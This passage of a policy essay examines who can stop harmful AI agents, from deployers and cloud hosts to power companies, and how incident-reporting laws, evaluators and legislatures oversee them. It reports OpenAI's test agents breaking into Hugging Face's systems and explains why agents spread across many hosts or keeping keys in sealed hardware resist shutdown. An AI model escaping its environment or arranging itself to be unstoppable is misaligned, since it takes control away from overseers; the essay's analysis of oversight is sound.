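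Override power is also useless to someone who doesn't know they need to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents while they were inside Hugging Face's systems, but it didn't yet know they were there.

### From the deployer to the power company

| Who can act | Legal basis | Time needed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own control of the agent | Seconds to minutes | Usually nothing |
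| Developer | Its terms of service | Minutes | The customer's other work with the model, or every customer's if the developer withdraws it |
| Cloud host | Its contract with the customer, or a court order | Minutes to hours | Everything else in the customer's account |
| Chip owner, if separate from the host | Ownership and the lease | Hours to days | Every program on those machines |
| Internet provider or domain company | Its contract, or a court order | Hours to days | Every service behind the same connection or name |
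| Electricity supplier | Grid rules and its contract | Minutes in an emergency | The whole building, unless it has backup power |

The times are rough estimates for a party that has already decided to act. Going to court first usually adds days or weeks, although a judge can issue a temporary order within hours. An American injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly acts together with the defendant. A cloud company that only rents out machines might deny that it is knowingly acting with the defendant.

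A developer's power to stop an agent depends on how it supplies the model. The developer can refuse requests to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Chip makers have even less control after a sale. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its processors have no "kill switches" and should not have them. The owner of the chips can still unplug them, and in a commercial cloud the owner is usually the host. According to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft control most of the world's largest data centres, so a few companies could stop many agents.

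Governments occasionally act on the machines themselves. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. A similar warrant might cover a harmful agent that had broken into other people's computers, but not one running on machines its owner had lawfully rented.

Stopping an agent doesn't always stop the harm. If the battery agent had already sent its commands, the batteries might have kept charging after the cloud company shut the agent down. Someone would have had to send a new command or disconnect the batteries in the buildings.

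### Infrastructural hardness

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the term "infrastructural hardness" for the degree to which the systems underneath an agent resist intervention, termination or collapse. Hardness increases when many independent machines run the agent, when only the agent holds the keys to its money and accounts, and when no single party can change its code. It also increases when the agent can pay for its own operation and when earlier design choices are difficult to reverse. Hardness does not depend on how capable the agent is, so a crude program on hard infrastructure may be more difficult to switch off than a brilliant agent in an ordinary cloud account.

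If the battery agent runs on one commercial cloud, the host can close the account and the agent stops within minutes.

If the firm instead spreads copies over three clouds so that a failure at one doesn't leave the batteries unattended, it can still stop them all, because it controls all three accounts. An outsider would have to persuade three hosts, each of which sees only part of the activity, and the remaining copies might take over the work of any that stopped. But if every copy sends its requests to the same developer's model, that developer can stop them all at once.

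An agent is easier to move between sites than a large model's training run. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates the portability of training as low, because thousands of chips have to work in close coordination, and the portability of inference (running a finished model) as medium. Cutting off one site could therefore halt a training run, but an agent could restart elsewhere.

An agent is hardest to stop when it runs on a decentralised network. Such a network typically includes a blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers maintain, and smart contracts, which are programs stored on that ledger. People rent out their computers to the network for digital tokens. Some of those computers have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. If the battery agent kept its keys there, no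 human would have them. The owner of a machine could still unplug it, but the network might move the work to another machine.

Hu and Rong call such an agent "sovereign", meaning only that no single party can end its operation. They don't claim that it has a right to continue.

### The arithmetic of fifty hosts

Suppose 50 independent hosts each run one copy of a harmful agent, and each host has a 95% chance of stopping its copy. The chance that every copy stops is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so at least one copy usually keeps running, even though 47 or 48 stop on average. For a 95% chance of stopping all of them, each host would need a success rate of about 99.9%.

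The figure of 0.95 is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that each host tries once, that one host's failure doesn't make another's more likely, and that the agent doesn't make new copies in the meantime. Coordination greatly changes the result.

| Situation | Chance that every copy stops |
|---|---|
| Each host tries once | 8% |
| Hosts that fail try a second time | 88% |
| Hosts that fail try up to three times | 99% |
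| One host refuses to act | 0% |
| All copies rely on one supplier, which cuts them off with probability 0.95 | 95% |

The second and third rows assume that a host that failed once has the same chance of success next time. This is reasonable if the host missed an email, but not if it is in a country that ignores the request. New copies of the agent made between rounds would also undo some of the progress. In January 2021, police in eight countries jointly took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of hijacked computers. By November, criminals had begun to rebuild it.

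Stopping every copy isn't always necessary. If 48 of 50 copies of the battery agent had stopped before midnight, the other two would probably not have overloaded a transformer. The 8% figure matters when one surviving copy can do serious damage or replace the others.

### Agents that nobody is supposed to switch off

Truth Terminal is one of three examples Hu and Rong give of agents with some independence from their makers. The researcher Andy Ayrey created it as performance art. It ran a social media account and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its supporters launched a cryptocurrency, GOAT, which was briefly worth $1 billion. Because an AI system cannot own property, a court would first have to decide which human owned the $50,000. For someone who lost money on GOAT, the problem would be that the people who launched the coin may not be the people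 who ran the account. But the social media platform X could easily stop the agent's posts by suspending the account.

Freysa was a game in which players tried to persuade an agent to hand over a prize fund. Humans could change its decision only by persuading it. This independence creates little legal difficulty because people designed the contest. A court would probably treat the agent's decisions as part of a game those people were running.

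Spore.fun is the hardest of the three to stop. Its agents keep their keys in sealed hardware, issue their own tokens and can create further agents. Hu and Rong report that even the developers cannot terminate the agents or obtain their keys. If one of these agents defrauded investors, a court could order the person who launched it to pay them back, but that person could not obey an order to switch the agent off.

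Hu and Rong argue that accountability "systematically evaporates" when an agent runs on many machines. Cable companies don't know what their cables carry, and the owners of the computers can't see inside the sealed hardware, so each can give a good reason why it should not answer for the agent. But a party that can't see what a program is doing may still be able to stop it. The owner of a computer can switch the machine off after a warning from the police, much as a landlord can act on a complaint about a flat without a camera inside.

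They also go too far in writing that validators, who add transactions to a blockchain's ledger, would break its rules by refusing particular ones. After the United States sanctioned a program called Tornado Cash in August 2022, many services that assemble new blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain left out the sanctioned ones and faced no penalty. By that November, services that did this supplied almost four-fifths of new blocks. Sanctioned transactions still went through in the remaining blocks, sometimes after a delay, so the refusals slowed Tornado Cash without stopping it.

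A large enough majority of a network can do more than one party acting alone. In 2016 a thief took more than $50 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of the network adopted new software that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the old ledger running. Hu and Rong accept that several parties acting together may achieve what one cannot.

An agent that runs on many machines needs money and has to buy things, which makes it depend on others. The companies that issue the largest dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens in a particular account. An agent that relies on a commercial model needs the developer to keep allowing it access, and one that raises money from the public needs an audience, usually on an ordinary platform. An agent that runs an open-weight model and has already saved enough cryptocurrency would be much less dependent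 on these companies.

Hu and Rong are more convincing about stopping an agent than about holding someone responsible for it. Releasing an agent without an off switch is a human decision. If the agent causes harm, a court can ask whether a careful person would have made that decision, even if nobody can reverse it.

### Courts and software that nobody controls

American courts have already dealt with people who tried to put software beyond anyone's control. The company bZeroX ran an illegal trading platform and then handed it to the Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation whose members govern software by voting with tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO in 2022 and won by default in June 2023 after the DAO did not defend itself. According to the CFTC (2023), the court held that the DAO was a "person" under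 the relevant statute and fined it $643,542. It also ordered the DAO, and any company that hosted its website or registered its domain name, to take the site down.

The commission had separately found the founders liable for the DAO's debts, partly because they were members. It is less clear who else could be liable. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* points out that the court linked membership to holding tokens when deciding whether the commission could serve papers on the DAO, and may not have meant this as a test of liability. In November 2024 another federal judge in California let an investor sue a different group, Lido DAO, on the theory that it was a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. The suit could also proceed against three large investment firms as alleged partners.

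Shutting down a website does not remove smart contracts from a blockchain, and the dispute over Tornado Cash tested whether the government could act against them. Tornado Cash pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't match deposits with withdrawals. Some users want privacy, but North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up control of at least 20 of its smart contracts in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, and six users sued.

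In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett wrote for a unanimous federal appeals court that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts. The statute lets the government block "property", which the court held must be something a person can own. Nobody could own these contracts, because nobody could alter them or exclude anyone from using them. Willett added that the contracts had kept running despite the sanctions, and that the North Koreans could still retrieve their money. The developers still controlled other Tornado Cash contracts and could have disconnected those.

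The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a Texas court barred it from reimposing them the next month.

*Van Loon* offers limited protection. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that its reasoning would not cover a network over which a DAO keeps some control. The ruling also leaves prosecutors largely free to pursue the people involved, according to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*. A Dutch court had already convicted one Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other, more serious charges. Prosecution is easier when a service has an identifiable operator. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*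 reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a similar service.

An AI agent only partly resembles the unchangeable contracts. Thousands of computers kept those contracts available, whereas a large model must run on particular machines that somebody owns. If investigators can find the machines, a court could address an order to their owner. The judges in *Van Loon* interpreted the word "property" in a sanctions statute and did not decide whether a court may order a host to switch off a computer.

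### Knowing who rents the machines

Banks have to check who their customers are, and governments have considered similar "know your customer" rules for cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department tell companies to refuse or restrict particular foreign customers. The department had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later.

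Identity checks on customers would give an investigator a name sooner, and agent registration would do much the same by attaching a name to the agent itself. Neither measure would stop an agent. The proposed identity checks also covered only foreign customers, so they would not have applied to an American company deploying a harmful agent.

The government has gone further in export controls on advanced chips. Until recently, these controls treated renting a chip differently from buying one. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, took the position in 2009 that cloud computing was outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore rent the same chips in another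 country's data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that exception. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule does not cover systems that recommend products or posts to shoppers and social media users.

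The rule's main purpose is to stop companies in those countries from training and running advanced models that could support military or intelligence work. Whether it applies depends on where the customer is headquartered and has little to do with whether a particular program is misbehaving. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A single agent needs only a small fraction of that, so the battery agent would be exempt because of its size as well as its owner's nationality.

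The rule treats linked data centres as one if they share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a single system among several buildings. This is a useful precedent for governing agents that run in many places, but the rule would not combine the computing power of separate cloud companies that have the same customer.

Even when the rule applies, it works too slowly to stop an agent. The bureau can refuse a licence, penalise a violation or cut a data centre off from future chips, but none of these measures shuts down a program that is already running. The records of who rents the chips may be more useful, if the bureau shares them with whoever is investigating the agent.

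An earlier rule, from January 2026, comes closer to supervising individual users. It allows some exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 if the exporter meets conditions including customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must list intended remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Like the November rule, it governs access to computing power and was not written to stop harmful agents.

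### Cutting the electricity

Texas has one of the clearest powers to cut off a data centre. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers electricity users that need 75 megawatts or more, about as much as 60,000 American homes. Large users that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator is already ordering blackouts. In a less severe emergency, the operator can require some large users to switch to their own backup generators or use less power.

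The legislature wanted to keep homes and hospitals supplied with electricity during a shortage, so a utility that used this power to stop a dangerous agent when electricity was plentiful would probably be acting outside the statute. Texas is also trying to control what data centres cost other people. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott announced that Amazon, Anthropic and four other companies would comply with new state rules, as WBAP's *Texas Data Centers* (2026) reports under a headline about making them "pay their own way". Voters in several states have since gone further and restricted the building of data centres.

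Cutting a data centre's power is a poor way to stop an agent. Backup generators may keep the data centre running for hours or days, and a copy of the agent in another state would keep running. Every other customer in the building could also lose service, perhaps including a hospital. Cutting the power makes more sense against a large training run, which is difficult to move, or when an agent has taken over the data centre's own systems and the staff have no other way to stop it.

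### Mistakes, bystanders and censorship

A cloud company that can shut down a harmful agent can also shut down a harmless system by mistake. In May 2024 a configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Members could not log in for about a week. UniSuper recovered partly because it had kept backups with another company. Spreading a system over several providers can therefore protect a useful service from one provider's mistake, but it also makes a harmful agent hard to stop.

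Court approval does not prevent errors. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court to give it control of 23 internet domains belonging to the company No-IP, because criminals were using some of the addresses to control infected computers. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but its systems could not handle the traffic. No-IP said about 1.8 million of its customers lost service. The judge had issued the order without hearing from No-IP, which said it would have blocked the criminals itself if Microsoft had asked.

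A host could wrongly shut down an agent, particularly because the evidence against it may be false. A stolen credential can make an innocent company's agent look responsible for an attack, and a competitor could send the host fabricated complaints. Even a justified shutdown can be dangerous if the agent is controlling equipment. Google's cooling system reduced this risk by letting operators take back control, and a battery controller could return to a safe setting when it loses contact with its agent.

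A company that can shut down a service can also decide what people may say on it. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon gave about a day's notice and said Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued, and the site was offline for about a month. People disagree about whether Amazon was right. No public official made the decision, and Parler had no regulator to appeal to. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now requires hosting companies to give customers specific reasons when they suspend a service over illegal content or a breach of their terms. American customers mostly have to rely on contracts that the hosts write.

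## What can voters and legislatures find out and decide?

Amazon did not need permission from any elected official to stop hosting Parler, and companies make most decisions about AI agents in the same way. To control those decisions, voters or their representatives must be able to find out what agents are doing and then change it. Several American states have passed laws that help them find out. Changing what agents do has proved harder, and when Americans voted directly on the AI industry in November 2026, they voted on data centres rather than AI agents.

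### Who has to report an incident

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final amendments in March 2026. Both laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

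The EU's AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
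| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | The model's developer |
| Trigger | Death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of the model; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
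| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both American laws give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the state's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by putting off its conclusion.

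A developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but no more than $1 million for its first violation in New York. The American fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but neither state sets a fine for those that fail to do so.

New York has started preparing to enforce the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration website on November 10 and that Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit a week later. The act makes large developers pay to run the new office. It also requires them to disclose their owners, but a listed company has to name only those with at least 50%. Anthropic may not have to name anyone,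 since Amazon and Google each hold less than 15%.

### Incidents that fall below the threshold

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The break-in hurt nobody, and nothing suggests that it caused close to $1 billion in damage.

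Another trigger that might apply requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to produce such deception. That exemption might not cover OpenAI's test, which the company designed to measure hacking. But OpenAI could argue that its agents got around a restriction without deceiving the company. The state passed the law to learn about such incidents, yet it may not have covered one of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026.

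The false murder tip and the spoiled vaccines would clearly fall below the threshold. If a patient had died in the blackout, the model's developer would have had to report it, but the developer might never have heard about the death. The energy-services firm would have had no duty under either state law. Members of the public can file reports in both states, and the receiving office may choose to review them, but this helps only if the victims know that a frontier model was involved.

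The EU's list of triggers is broader because it includes serious harm to property, without a $1 billion minimum. It may still miss a single tripped transformer, because engineers can reverse the disruption. The AI Act has another reporting duty for suppliers of high-risk systems, including some that keep electricity networks safe, but that duty depends on the Act's high-risk rules, which the Commission has proposed to delay.

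### Agents that work only inside the company

Developers use many of the most capable agents only internally, to write code, run experiments and test other models. Both American laws apply to these agents, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, whether or not it sells the model. Whoever files an incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

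Readers can learn less from the summaries than they might expect, because the developer carries out the assessment and decides what to put in the summary. The developer can also propose a different schedule, which the office has to agree to in New York but which requires only notice in California.

European law is weaker here because the AI Act mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing before then. A company could probably run thousands of agents on an unreleased model for its own research without having to report them to the AI Office. The exemption is much harder to claim if the same model also supports a product the company sells in Europe.

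### Reports that the public can't read

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so nobody can use those laws to find out, for example, whether OpenAI told California about the break-in. In New York the public will have to wait for an annual report, starting in 2028, that contains only "anonymized and aggregated information". Readers may learn very little from it, because few companies are large enough to qualify and serious incidents should be rare. If there is only one incident in a year, the office can hardly describe it without revealing which company had it.

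Legislators may learn more than voters. California's officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's office can share such reports with other government bodies at its discretion. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sharing them securely between states through a platform that financial regulators already have. That would help officials in a state without its own law, but not the public there.

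Most of what the public learns comes from the companies themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They can black out trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

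AEI's argument is strongest where a framework contains specific promises, since both states can fine a large developer for breaking them. The threat of fines also gives developers a reason to promise less. It is easier to show that a company broke the promise "we will stop a test within an hour of an alarm" than the promise "we will respond appropriately". New York's law requires a description "in detail", and how strictly the new office interprets that phrase may matter more than the size of the fines.

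Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects certain staff of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't protect staff for talking to a newspaper, though the public learned about Kiro that way.

A legislature can also demand answers itself. Congress and its committees can call witnesses and subpoena documents, and a public hearing creates a record that anyone can read. But hearings depend on the majority's interest, and a committee that has never heard of an incident doesn't know what to ask for.

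### Washington and the states

These state laws could be short-lived. According to CSIS, the federal government "has actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI out of concern that it will slow development. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

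Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' success in the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thinks it could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

If a federal rule on incident reports is at least as strict as New York's, the state can let developers follow it instead, provided they send New York a copy of each report. A single federal standard would spare companies some duplicated work and protect people in states that have no law. But if Congress overrode the states' reporting duties without replacing them, the public would again depend on voluntary disclosure.

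### Model deployment cards

Incident laws cover rare disasters. Hadfield and colleagues propose a "model deployment card" for learning about ordinary behaviour. Developers already publish model cards when they release a model, but these are based mainly on tests done before the release. A deployment card would report what the model did afterwards. Companies might issue one every quarter, with some information public and the rest available only to auditors or regulators.

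Part of the card would describe how customers used the model, such as how often people misused it, how many attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded, and how honest and reliable it was. The rest would describe the developer's own use. This part could cover attempts by agents to escape, signs of collusion between them, how long they can run on their own, and how many employees have access to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy.

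Hadfield and colleagues point out that developers already hold most of this data. They hope that one company will publish a card voluntarily and that public pressure will lead others to do the same, perhaps with legislation later. But as with Anthropic's disclosures, the first company to publish may look worse than competitors that publish nothing.

A company would also have to report on its card how many sessions it checked. Suppose one developer finds 40 escape attempts in 100 million sessions, while another finds 5 in 1 million. The second developer's rate is higher, at 5 per million compared with 0.4. These rates aren't reliably comparable if the two companies define an escape attempt differently. A legislature or regulator could set common definitions, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary cards for long.

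Some harms wouldn't appear on any developer's card. The developer would have learned about the blackout only if the energy-services firm or the power company had told it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

If a company writes its own deployment card, someone else has to check it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently given outsiders access to do this kind of work.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, the nonprofit that helped review the Hugging Face break-in, now have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. The company compares them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

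OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger, because employee-like access makes it easier to come across things nobody thought to put in an agreement. OpenAI has the advantage of inviting four organisations, which may notice different things. The review of the Hugging Face break-in did not cover the missed warnings, which suggests that a review's scope matters more than its redactions.

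METR has less authority over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. A bank examiner works for a public agency, has a legal right to see the bank's records, and can start a process that ends in a binding order. METR has access only because Anthropic agreed to give it. It can warn the public, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything, and it doesn't answer to voters. A legislature could change this by giving evaluators a legal right of access and requiring them to report to a public agency, which would make the final decision.

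### Votes on data centres

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

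Bolden writes in *AI's Dirty Secret* that a single data centre can use more than 2 billion gallons of water a year, and that residents pay higher electricity bills to fund the power lines it needs. Bolden calls the result a "democratic deficit". Local zoning boards make many of the decisions, though they more often deal with petrol stations and storage sheds. Bolden would keep the boards but fit them into regional and national plans, and have developers pay into a fund for local utilities.

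The November measures restrict construction but don't govern what an agent may do, and an agent doesn't have to run near the people it affects. If the clinic's neighbours had banned data centres from their town, the battery agent could still have caused the blackout from machines in another state. Enough local bans might slow the whole industry by making computing scarcer, but that would affect agents that schedule hospital appointments as well as those that break into servers.

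In the battery case, local government's more useful power is over the batteries themselves. A building code, or the power company's conditions for connecting a battery, could limit how much charging one transformer has to support. The limit would work whether a person or an AI agent gave the command to charge, and officials could write it without knowing anything about AI.

Cities have much less room to regulate the developers. California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, though a city can still refuse to let a developer build a data centre. A sensible reason for the override is that a developer could hardly follow hundreds of different local standards for one model. But Californians who want different standards have to go through the state legislature or Congress.

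### Legislatures that tried to go further

State legislatures have voted for stronger controls on AI than became law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was removed during the legislature's negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

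Both governors were elected too, so neither outcome was undemocratic. But the duties to publish and report survived, while the provisions that would have let a state stop something did not.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving the federal government a power of that kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading developers. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

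David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The usual worry is that large companies ask for expensive rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. For instance, if outside testing costs $10 million a year, a company that earns $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on it, while one that earns $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Anthropic could also help shape the rules, since it knows more about its models than any legislator does.

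Parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A waiting period would first restrict the company with the strongest model, and a government with the power to block training could block Anthropic's too. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Sacks could reply that their support makes the problem worse, because the leading companies might all prefer a slower race that nobody new can join.

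Congress could test the accusation by writing a rule that exempts companies whose models are well behind the leaders', has public officials choose the evaluators, and requires the regulator to publish its reasons. If the large developers then withdrew their support, Sacks would have a good case. A rule that favours a company can still be worth having, so Congress shouldn't judge it only by its effect on competitors.

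Amodei's plan covers how developers build and test their models. It might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which resulted from a test, but not the blackout, because the energy-services firm could have connected a thoroughly tested model to the same batteries and still left out the limit.

### Would it help to treat AI as a public utility?

Legislatures have regulated powerful private infrastructure before. Early electricity companies competed with separate wires and incompatible currents. American states eventually gave each company a territory of its own, and in return a public commission controlled its prices and made it serve everyone there. A commission might similarly require cloud companies or AI developers to serve all customers on fair terms, so that they couldn't ruin a business by cutting off its access to a model.

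Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, thinks this approach would solve only part of the problem. Public utility law is good at making sure people have access to a service, but much worse at dealing with how the infrastructure is arranged and where its inputs come from. Cohen writes that energy and water regulation has already struggled with both.

Cohen writes about the huge datasets that developers use to train models. Technology companies built many of them to track people and keep their attention, and Cohen argues that this shapes what the models produce. Equal access to a model doesn't correct a flaw that comes from its data. As part of a wider framework, Cohen would make companies disclose how they put the datasets together. Cohen also observes that once people are used to infrastructure, they don't notice it until it breaks. That may explain why no elected body had discussed one firm's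 control of a district's batteries before the blackout.

The distinction between access and arrangement also applies to agents. A commission could guarantee the energy-services firm a fair price for using a model, but it would still have to decide separately whether one agent should control 300 buildings' batteries. A strict duty to serve everyone might make it harder to cut off an agent that looked dangerous, because a developer or host would first need a legal reason. Any such duty would need an exception for emergencies.

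### Power without matching accountability

In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces preparing to attack Russian positions in Crimea found that in some areas they could not connect to Starlink, the satellite network Elon Musk controls. Musk later indicated that he had not switched the network off but had declined to activate it over parts of Crimea. Schramm (2026), in *Infrastructural Ordering*, considers this difference secondary because either way one person made the decision without a government order.

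Schramm argues from cases like this that the power of infrastructure owners grows without matching accountability. Owners can control what other people are able to do by changing the equipment, without issuing a rule or an order, but accountability mostly works through rules. The law also tends to treat the owners' decisions as ordinary business.

By Schramm's definition, a large company has it only if others depend on its system across several areas of life, cannot easily replace that system, and find their choices limited by how it is built. Schramm thinks cloud services and the leading AI models are getting close to meeting this definition. The battery agent would not qualify, because the property company could replace it within weeks.

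One of Schramm's own examples suggests that AI models do not yet give companies Musk's kind of control. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and OpenAI apparently moved quickly to take its place. If the Pentagon could change suppliers that easily, Anthropic did not have that kind of control. The case is also a warning about public control, because an elected government wanted fewer limits on an AI system than a private company did. Giving the government the final decision would not have protected people from surveillance. They would have needed the courts or Congress to restrain the government.

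Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further than Schramm and treat some advanced AI systems as powerful actors themselves. They add AI to the people, the state and businesses as a fourth "societal actor". They say this describes what AI systems do in society and does not make AI a person. They think lawmakers go wrong by comparing AI to something familiar, such as a product or a platform, because each comparison hides part of AI's influence.

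Their remedy borrows from constitutions, which divide power so that each branch can restrain the others. It distinguishes five kinds of power: economic power, physical power, authoritative power, power over what people know, and power over the stories people believe. A legislature could use this list to look for unchecked power. For example, the battery agent had physical power over a whole district, and only the firm running the agent could limit that power.

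The weak point in treating AI as a fourth actor is its separation from business. Branches of government can check one another because different people run them and can refuse to cooperate. An AI system usually runs on a company's machines, under instructions that the company can rewrite. Counting the system as a separate actor could make the company look like another party trying to cope with AI, when the company is in charge of it. This is close to the "agency washing" that Timaite and Castelle warn about. Treating AI as a fourth actor makes more sense for agents that even their makers can't stop, like those on Spore.fun.

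### Don't elected bodies already rule through courts and agencies?

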